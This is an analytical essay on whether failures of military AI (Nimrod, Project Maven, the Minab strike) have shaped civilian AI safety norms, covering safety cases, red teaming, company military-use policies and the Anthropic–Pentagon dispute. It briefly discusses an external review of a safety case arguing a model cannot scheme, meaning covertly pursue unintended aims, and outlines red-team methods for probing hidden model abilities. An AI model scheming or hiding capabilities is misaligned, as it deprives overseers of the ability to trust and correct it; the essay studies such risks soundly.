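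Haddon-Cave's proposal was quite different. As Feakins and colleagues point out, he meant the risk case to replace the safety case, not accompany it. He also distrusted outsiders because he had seen consultants write about aircraft they had never visited, whereas *Safety Cases* relies on them. The change is reasonable because the incentives differ. The Nimrod's crews had good reason to want an honest assessment of the aircraft they flew in, but an AI company gains commercially if others judge its model safe.

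The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a safety case may leave out important risks, and suggested reviewing it alongside a risk case from third-party experts. According to Feakins and colleagues, the report took this directly from *Safety Cases*. A policymaker could therefore act on the idea without knowing that it goes back to the Nimrod aircraft fire.

The trace is unusually good and the dates are in the right order, but the difference test gives a mixed result. AI researchers probably would not have used the distinctive name "risk case" without Haddon-Cave. Most of his criticisms, though, were not new, as he said himself. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already found safety cases that were bureaucratic, written by outside experts and aimed at satisfying regulators.

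*Safety Cases* also cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the point that safety arguments often leave out important dangers. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a critique on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson complains that Leveson gave Nimrod too much weight compared with evidence in favour of safety cases. If he is criticising the paper that *Safety Cases* cites, as seems likely, then Leveson's support for the point rests partly on Nimrod and is not fully independent.

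Health care provided another route. Sujan (2016), writing about safety cases in medicine, cites Haddon-Cave for the criticism that such cases encourage a "tick-box" approach. Both Buhl's team and Clymer's team cite Sujan's work.

Nimrod still cannot count as feedback from a battlefield autonomy incident. Its contribution to AI is also only a recommendation, and no AI company is known to have had to answer a risk case before releasing a model. But it does show how a lesson from a military accident can reach civilians. The government published the whole review, and Haddon-Cave wrote about safety cases in general as well as one aircraft's fuel system. Under the American rule on safety privilege, the findings of a safety investigation into such a crash would normally have been withheld from the public.

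### Whether AI developers learned the lesson

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers have adopted the method properly. In aviation, a safety case covers a system from the first design decisions to its retirement. In most AI safety cases, developers argue, once a model is finished, that tests have found nothing dangerous enough to prevent its release.

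Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines by firing birds at them, but an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it survived the test. The people who prepared Nimrod's safety case made a similar mistake when they treated 30 years of flying as proof that the aircraft was sound.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside team's assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular. They support independent review because developers have conflicting incentives and tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already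 believe. Haddon-Cave would presumably agree with this reasoning, but most auditors would too, so it is not specific to military safety.

### Hazard analysis

The US Department of Defense sets out its approach to hazards in the standard MIL-STD-882. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* summarises this approach as eliminating hazards where possible, reducing the risk from the rest, and setting thresholds for acceptable risk. Engineers first list what could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and change the design or add safeguards. Somebody with authority must then accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further.

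Feakins and colleagues show how this might work for a language model. The developer cannot remove all the information relevant to making weapons from the training data, so the hazard remains. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests lowers the risk, and further safeguards lower it again. A named person then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The written record lets outsiders see which decisions the developer made and why.

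The documented sources for such work in AI are mostly civilian. Feakins and colleagues use definitions from an international guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Safety Cases* borrows a civil aviation chart that ranks each danger by likelihood and severity. Nobody appears to have documented a route from MIL-STD-882 into NIST's voluntary AI framework. Similar steps in the two would be weak evidence of a link, because nuclear, chemical and car engineers follow them too. MIL-STD-882 therefore fails the trace test, even when considered only as a borrowed method.

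Modern risk analysis has an older military connection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped develop ways to calculate the risks of a new technology and compare them with what the public would accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. The people who had this expertise took it from weapons to power stations, and the paper does not attribute it to any battlefield failure.

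### Red teams

The term "red teaming" is usually traced to war games in which one side plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the practice and stage attacks on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. In AI, it generally means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards.

*Safety Cases* describes a more systematic version. A red team lists ways someone could use a model to cause a disaster, then designs harmless tasks that require similar skills. Developers train the model on human examples of those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions would not reveal. If the model still fails, they have some evidence that it could not carry out the real plan. The argument depends on the red team being about as inventive as the people who might misuse the model, which is hard to prove.

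Red teaming plausibly reached AI from war games by way of computer security, but Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that little of the original method survived. A security red team tests a particular organisation's defences, including its people, while an AI red team often tests a general-purpose model with no particular setting in mind. Khlaaf and West think AI developers are doing a form of stress testing without the safety requirements needed to define a failure. Armed forces may have supplied the name and the idea of a staged enemy, but no one is known to have traced the AI practice to a battlefield autonomy incident.

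### Test and evaluation

Defence engineers distinguish between verifying that a system meets its specification and validating that it does its job where people will use it. A targeting program could pass the first check by recognising trucks in a set of test images and still fail the second in dust, or when crews are tired. NIST's AI framework also uses the combined term "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The shared vocabulary suggests contact between defence and civilian AI, but it does not show which field learned from the other or that any incident played a part.

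In *Breaking Defense*, Michael O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, recommends applying the flight-testing practice of "envelope expansion" to AI. Test pilots first taxi a new aircraft, then fly it briefly around the airfield, and gradually move towards the speeds and heights at which it might fail. The results determine the limits for ordinary pilots. An AI developer could similarly begin with the uses it understands best and permit harder ones as evidence accumulates, although O'Connor admits that an AI system's limits are much harder to map than an aircraft's.

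He also points to MIL-STD-1797, a military standard for aircraft handling that covers how an aircraft behaves with a pilot at the controls as well as by itself. Civil aviation has similar requirements, so AI developers could learn this lesson from either military or civil practice. His article is a proposal, not evidence that anyone has followed it. The lessons come from a century of often fatal flight testing, most of which had nothing to do with autonomy or combat.

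Armed forces have also looked to civilians for help. A 2019 CNA report advised the US Navy that it would need to work with industry and universities on the technical risks of AI, though the Navy could study mission-specific risks itself. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima later had the job of working out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. Khlaaf and West criticise it for relying on the general capability tests that AI companies favour, when it could have built on the military's own safety procedures.

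## How AI companies changed their rules on military use

Safety standards usually take years to change, but a company can rewrite its own policy in a day. If failures in war influence anyone in civilian AI quickly, the effect should show in the rules that AI companies set for military customers. Companies have changed those rules several times since 2018, sometimes to allow more. Most such rules restrain armies and are at best on the edge of what counts as a civilian AI safety norm, though Google's first set also covered its civilian products. These are the main changes, beside the wartime events that might have prompted them:

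| Date | Event in war, or reporting on it | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Maven's models reach Somalia | |
| June 2018 | | Google pledges not to build weapons |
| January 2024 | | OpenAI drops its blanket ban on military use |
| April 2024 | *+972* describes Lavender | |
| February 2025 | | Google deletes its pledge |
| August 2025 | Press reports on Israeli surveillance of Palestinians | |
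| September 2025 | | Microsoft cuts off services to an Israeli unit |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces capture Venezuela's president | |
| 9 January 2026 | | The Pentagon orders "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 26 February 2026 | | Anthropic refuses those terms |
| 27 February 2026 | | Trump bans Anthropic's products from federal agencies, and OpenAI announces a Pentagon deal |
| 28 February 2026 | A US missile strike hits the school in Minab | |
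| 3 March 2026 | | The Pentagon formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 6 July 2026 | A Russian drone kills three people in Zaporizhzhia | |

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google worked on computer vision for Project Maven early in the programme. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons, as well as surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

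No known incident prompted the Google employees' protest against Project Maven. Maven's models had been deployed in Somalia for a few months, but nobody had publicly connected them to a bad strike. The employees objected to Google being in the business of war at all, so a perfectly accurate model would not have satisfied them.

The episode shows that an argument about a military contract can change civilian rules. Pichai's principles applied to all of Google's AI and called for safety testing, human control and the avoidance of unfair bias. Google might have published similar principles without the protest, since Microsoft had set out its own that January, but it seems less likely that Google would have made the promise about weapons.

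Google deleted its list of forbidden AI uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in developing it. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out weapons.

Google dropped its pledge ten months after the reports about Lavender, so they could have influenced the decision, but the change loosened the company's rules instead of tightening them. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses before those reports appeared. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the Pentagon had hired Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work.

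### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners, including *+972*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of their sources said the unit had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after an internal review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting.

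There is strong evidence that the *Guardian*'s reporting led to the decision. Smith publicly credited the newspaper, and the decision came seven weeks after its article. Microsoft also seems unlikely to have acted without the reporting, because in May it had said it had no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith explained that the company does not look at its customers' content, so the journalists' sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out itself.

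Microsoft's response is the best-documented case of an AI company acting on reports from a war, but it is not feedback from a battlefield autonomy incident. Microsoft was enforcing a rule it already had. Its terms of service forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company had applied that principle for two decades. As far as the reports show, nothing had malfunctioned, since the unit meant to collect the calls, so Microsoft learned what a customer was doing but nothing about why software fails.

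### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

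In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, for different reasons. One was on surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive argued that the law had not kept up with AI (Amodei, 2026). The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought this was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal.

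His argument about weapons was mainly technical. He wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not reject such weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also thought the weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops, so they would need oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist.

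The limits cannot be a response to the strike on Minab. The statement is dated 26 February, two days before the strike, and the limits are older than the statement. The court found that the Pentagon's usage policy had contained both limits "at all times", and the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025.

Anthropic's proposals could in theory draw on an earlier case, such as the use of Lavender in Gaza, but the company gave another source for them. Amodei wrote in an email to the Pentagon on 15 January that they "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, which Anthropic had learned about from its own training and testing. The only battlefield he mentioned in his February statement was Ukraine, where he considered partially autonomous weapons vital. Somebody at Anthropic may well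 have had Gaza in mind, but the company's tests would have been reason enough for the weapons limit, so the limit fails the difference test as well as the trace test.

Anthropic's limits would also not have kept Claude out of the Minab strike, the best-known American failure of the following months. A person approved the target. The limit on weapons covers only those that act alone, and neither limit stops a model from helping to find or rank targets for people to approve.

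### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument, made by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was that elected leaders and their commanders choose how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms.

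A more practical worry was that a supplier might interfere during a war. In a memo dated 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during operations, and that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account of the meeting is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a supplier's approval.

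Michael also cited an actual operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive mission abroad, which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

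Of the wartime events, that raid had the best-documented effect on the dispute, but it was not a battlefield autonomy incident, since nobody reported that Claude had made a mistake. It reduced the Pentagon's trust in a supplier, which is not a change in civilian norms. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use the previous autumn, so the raid did not create that demand.

The California case undermined some of the Pentagon's technical claims. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and a deployed model does not change by itself. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. Michael's behaviour was also hard to reconcile with his memo. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal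 designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two designations and two courts

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company went to two courts to challenge the designations.

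One of the laws covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic in March and again on 27 August. In her August order, she found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had denied it a fair process and had no basis for believing it was a saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

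The other law, from 2018, is broader. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, read it as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The court said on 25 September that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic may have no remote switch. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation.

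The vote was two to one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat.

The war in Iran made the D.C. Circuit more reluctant to intervene in this case. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter, weighing one company's financial losses against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That reasoning did not depend on what had gone wrong in Minab.

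Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

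The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Its technology chief confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon, which was the only technical question in the dispute, so nine months of litigation produced almost no public evidence on it.

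### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said existing laws and Pentagon policies already reflected both principles.

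Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law permitted more, while OpenAI largely tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. The difference would matter in practice if the law or policy changed. OpenAI also added technical protections, saying its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software it controls, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct rival that had just taken over his customer, and his memo does not show how well the protections work.

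The OpenAI arrangement may be better for feedback, whatever its merits as a restraint. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The military version has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two limits into its models as well as its contracts, but the California court found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce it technically. If Claude had dropped a warning from a target file, Anthropic would have learned of it only if the Pentagon or a journalist told it. Under OpenAI's arrangement, engineers with clearance who run the safety software themselves might notice such a fault, but secrecy rules could still stop them from telling the colleagues who build the civilian version.

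### After Minab and Zaporizhzhia

No AI company is known to have cited Minab or Zaporizhzhia as a reason for changing its usage policy, safety framework or model specification (the document that sets out how a model should behave).

A few events fell close to the Minab strike in time but have no other apparent link to it. In early March, days after the strike, OpenAI added clearer wording on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement, after critics complained that the original was too weak. The change was unrelated to targeting in Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon also kept exchanging contract drafts after the strike, but they were still arguing about the two limits that had divided them in December, and the court's account of the negotiations does not mention the school. More than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on the military use of the company's Gemini models, but they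 sent their letter on 26 February, before the war began.

Someone at one of these companies may have had Minab in mind while revising a policy, but companies update their policies often and seldom explain every change. Any rule they tightened later in 2026 would automatically pass the timing test, so that test is nearly worthless here without evidence linking the change to Minab.

Companies also have good reasons not to mention these incidents. Nobody has established what Claude did in the Minab strike, if anything, and the Pentagon's findings are secret. Citing the school might have strengthened Anthropic's argument about reliability, but it would also have raised the question of whether Claude had helped choose the target. A company that makes chatbots could reasonably think it had little to learn from Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was built to recognise propane tanks.

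Records of what these companies do for the military are hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on documents that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

### Whether military adoption lowers civilian standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West warn that if armed forces accept unreliable AI, civilian institutions may come to accept it too. They published the paper before the Anthropic dispute, which provides evidence both for and against their warning.

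Their argument assumes that nobody can call a system safe without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, and that the public should decide this through its institutions. Their model is nuclear power, where experts estimated the risks, and elected representatives and regulators decided what to tolerate. One of those experts, the engineer Chauncey Starr, paired an upper limit on deaths from nuclear power with a design target at least a thousand times lower. Many industries now grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, from up to one time in ten at the lowest grade to no more than once in 10,000 at the highest. Lavender's reported error rate of 10% would barely reach the lowest grade, though the comparison is loose because the grades apply to safeguards, not to programs that label people.

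One objection is that a fixed threshold is the wrong test for work that people already do badly. If human analysts kept a school on a target list for years, software that made fewer such mistakes would save lives even if it fell short of an engineering standard. Khlaaf and West reply that average human performance is a poor benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a fair reason for extra caution, but it does not show that comparing AI with people is useless.

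The paper says that governments have set no risk thresholds for AI and that developers have filled the gap. It points to company frameworks that promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or what probability of one would be too high. This was largely true when the paper was written, and it mostly still is. California has since defined catastrophic risk by a number of deaths and injuries, but it has not said what probability of such an event is tolerable.

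The Anthropic dispute complicates Khlaaf and West's argument. Following Starr, they see it as a sign of autocracy when technical experts decide how much risk society should take. Hegseth made a similar complaint about "unelected tech executives". By Khlaaf and West's principle, Anthropic's refusal was also a case of technologists setting the acceptable level of risk, although in the cautious direction. They would presumably answer that a single defence secretary is no substitute for democratic deliberation either. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the thresholds.

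They also claim that AI developers have stripped safety terms of their meaning and used the supposed race with China to rush unproven systems into military service. They cite the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which handed over to a new unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". In Gaza, they point to Israel's use of commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic. They also cite a program that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, and so missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat.

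This evidence shows that armies have fielded badly tested systems, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI developers' vocabulary was the cause. The Israeli army did not need an AI company's definition of a safety case to adopt Lavender. In 2026, the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions, and Anthropic, a developer that emphasizes AI safety, refused. Hegseth's January memo on AI dismissed older ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism", and he seems to have needed little persuading to loosen restrictions. In his statement, however, Amodei touted Anthropic as the first frontier company on the government's classified networks and presented AI as a means to defeat autocratic adversaries. Google gave a similar reason when it deleted its pledge. The evidence therefore supports Khlaaf and West's claim about the appeal to competition better than their claim about vocabulary.

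The last step matters most for civilian norms and has the least support. Khlaaf and West say that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so weak military thresholds could spread to policing, energy and border control. For this they cite only a 2018 conference presentation, "Nato use of civil standards", whose title describes influence in the opposite direction. They do say that influence runs both ways, and they say only that the danger "may" arise. But they give no example of a civilian regulator or company accepting a weaker test because an army had done so.

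Claude Gov is a small piece of evidence against the view that relaxing military rules automatically relaxes civilian ones. Anthropic gave the military a version with looser rules while keeping stricter ones for the public. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with it on an arrangement suited to its mission. That loosened the rules for a civilian user, but disease researchers needed the change for their work, and the military was not involved.

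The ban on Anthropic suggests another way Khlaaf and West could still turn out to be right. The company refused two military uses, and within days it had lost the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies as customers. Judge Lin found the ban unlawful, but other suppliers saw that a refusal can lose them customers. A company might now hesitate to refuse a request from a police force or a border agency. Nobody has yet shown that a company has relaxed a civilian safeguard for that reason, and it would be hard to prove, since a company that did so quietly would have no reason to explain why.

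## Whether failures in war resemble failures in civilian use

Military findings would help civilian developers only if civilian systems can fail in similar ways. Armed forces and civilians share a lot of technology, and some failures look much the same in both settings. But war has features with no close civilian equivalent, and the evidence from it lacks the figures needed to calculate failure rates.

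### Sharing a part and sharing a risk

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI as unusually small. Maven, for example, includes Claude, and Albergotti reports that Palantir built it on Gotham, a platform that police forces and private companies have also used.

Military and civilian systems can share a component without sharing the same risk. The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia module, but the module runs whatever software the buyer loads, so the crash gives a maker of warehouse robots no particular reason to distrust the module. A shared language model matters more. If Claude tended to omit a warning about a file's age when summarising a long document, it might do so for a bank as well as for a targeting team, although the military has its own version.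 Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude worked as an interface between Maven's other components and did not itself recommend targets. If so, findings about Maven would be more useful to Gotham's customers than to Claude's.

### Old records and unfamiliar conditions

In the Minab strike, reviewers relied on a record that was years out of date, and reviewers in civilian organisations also rely on files that lack important facts. ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor. When he appealed, a Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test.

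The US military has acted on the problem of old records. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. Palantir could presumably offer similar checks to its civilian customers, but no published account shows that it has.

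In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Erfan (2026) writes that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. (The headline is stronger than the text, which lists AI as one of several causes.) Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, each side thought the check was someone else's job. A hospital that runs one company's software on another company's records could easily have the same problem. Maven's new alerts might make the problem at Central Command worse by giving staff more reason to leave the check to the software.

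Models also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%. The general who described the model blamed the wrong training data.

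The false confidence is probably the more dangerous fault, because operators can check everything if they know a model is usually wrong, but may check nothing if they see a score of 90%. A hospital would face the same danger if it used a model trained on images from different scanners. Civilian researchers already know this problem well, so military findings would mostly add examples, though these might be unusually varied. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data developers use to build and verify their systems.

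### How long a reviewer might have had

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people have no time to examine what they approve. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer working without pause would have had 86 seconds for each target. More reviewers would have had longer, and shifts or repeated reviews would have shortened the time again:

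time per review = (reviewers × hours each one works × 3,600) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

| Reviewers | Everyone works 24 hours, one review per target | Everyone works 12 hours, three reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 hours | 8 hours |

The real staffing is unknown, so any row could be closest to the truth. The last column assumes three reviews because Defense One describes intelligence staff, a weapons specialist and a lawyer all taking part before planners turn the list into orders. The rows for 20 and 2,000 match two real targeting teams. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that about 20 people using Maven in Army exercises matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq War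 team of more than 2,000. Those totals cover every job on the team, not only review.

Planners had also listed many fixed targets in advance. If reviewers had two extra days before the war, every figure in the table would triple, but they may have had far more than 1,000 sites to examine. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.

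CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Unless total reviewer hours also rose tenfold, reviewers spent less time on each target, on average.

Faster targeting need not mean less thought. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, eight hours of work on a target included about 14 minutes of analysis, so software that did all the collecting could cut the total to 14 minutes without reducing the analysis. CSIS therefore thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, while Defense One concludes from Minab that targeting had become too fast for people to validate the data.

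Minab does not settle this disagreement, because the right information may have mattered more than time. A reviewer could have spent half an hour on a record labelled "military facility" and learned nothing, while a recent satellite image of the playground might have raised doubts in seconds. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends shifting human judgement to the period before an operation, when nobody is in a hurry. That makes sense for fixed sites, but reviewers had years to notice the school and missed it.

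The Army's ultimate goal is for Maven to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a CSET report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, though not every tactical decision is about whether to strike.

### Fifty denials at a time

Health insurance provides a well-documented civilian case of people quickly approving a machine's recommendations. Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and flagged mismatches for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months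 in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That adds up to 100 hours of review for all the claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) identifies the legal question as whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires. In March 2025, a federal court allowed a class action to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

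PxDx is not a clear case of automation bias. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created it, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that checking each one by hand would cost too much. If he is right, the doctors didn't look because the company had designed the process so that they wouldn't need to, not because they trusted the software too much. At Central Command, people apparently were supposed to look. Yet usage logs from the two organisations might look alike, since both could show very short reviews and few rejections, so a regulator who found that pattern would still have to ask why it arose.

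Mistakes in civilian use are also easier to discover. Van Terheyden received a letter, appealed, and won when an outside doctor reviewed his case seven months after the test. Nobody could appeal against the strike on Minab. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrongful denials would probably have gone unnoticed.

Cigna adopted PxDx before Project Maven existed, and ProPublica exposed it three years before Minab. Regulators therefore already had a civilian reason to measure review times.

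### Enemies, intended harm and accepted risk

In war, somebody is usually trying to make the software fail. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases in the AI Incident Database, found that people also do this to civilian systems. In one case, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google would show them to people searching for Jewish baby strollers. Like soldiers setting out a decoy, they changed the system's input rather than the system itself. The difference is mostly one of degree, because few civilian developers face an opponent with an army's resources.

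Weapons also cause harm when they work as intended. Hoffmann calls this "harm by design" and distinguishes it from failures of AI or human oversight, but accepts that a system built to do harm can also malfunction. A car maker wants fewer collisions of every kind, but an army wants to hit some people and not others, so a weapon that fires less often is not necessarily better.

This difference matters less for civilian systems that do unwelcome things to people on purpose, such as rejecting an insurance claim or freezing a bank account. The worry there is that the system has picked the wrong person. In this respect, Maven is more like PxDx than like a self-driving car.

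War and civilian use differ more sharply in how much risk is accepted. *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (Bellotti, 2021) contrasts manoeuvring on a battlefield with delivering packages in a suburb. Humanitarian law lets a commander accept some harm to civilians, but a delivery company has no comparable excuse for injuring pedestrians.

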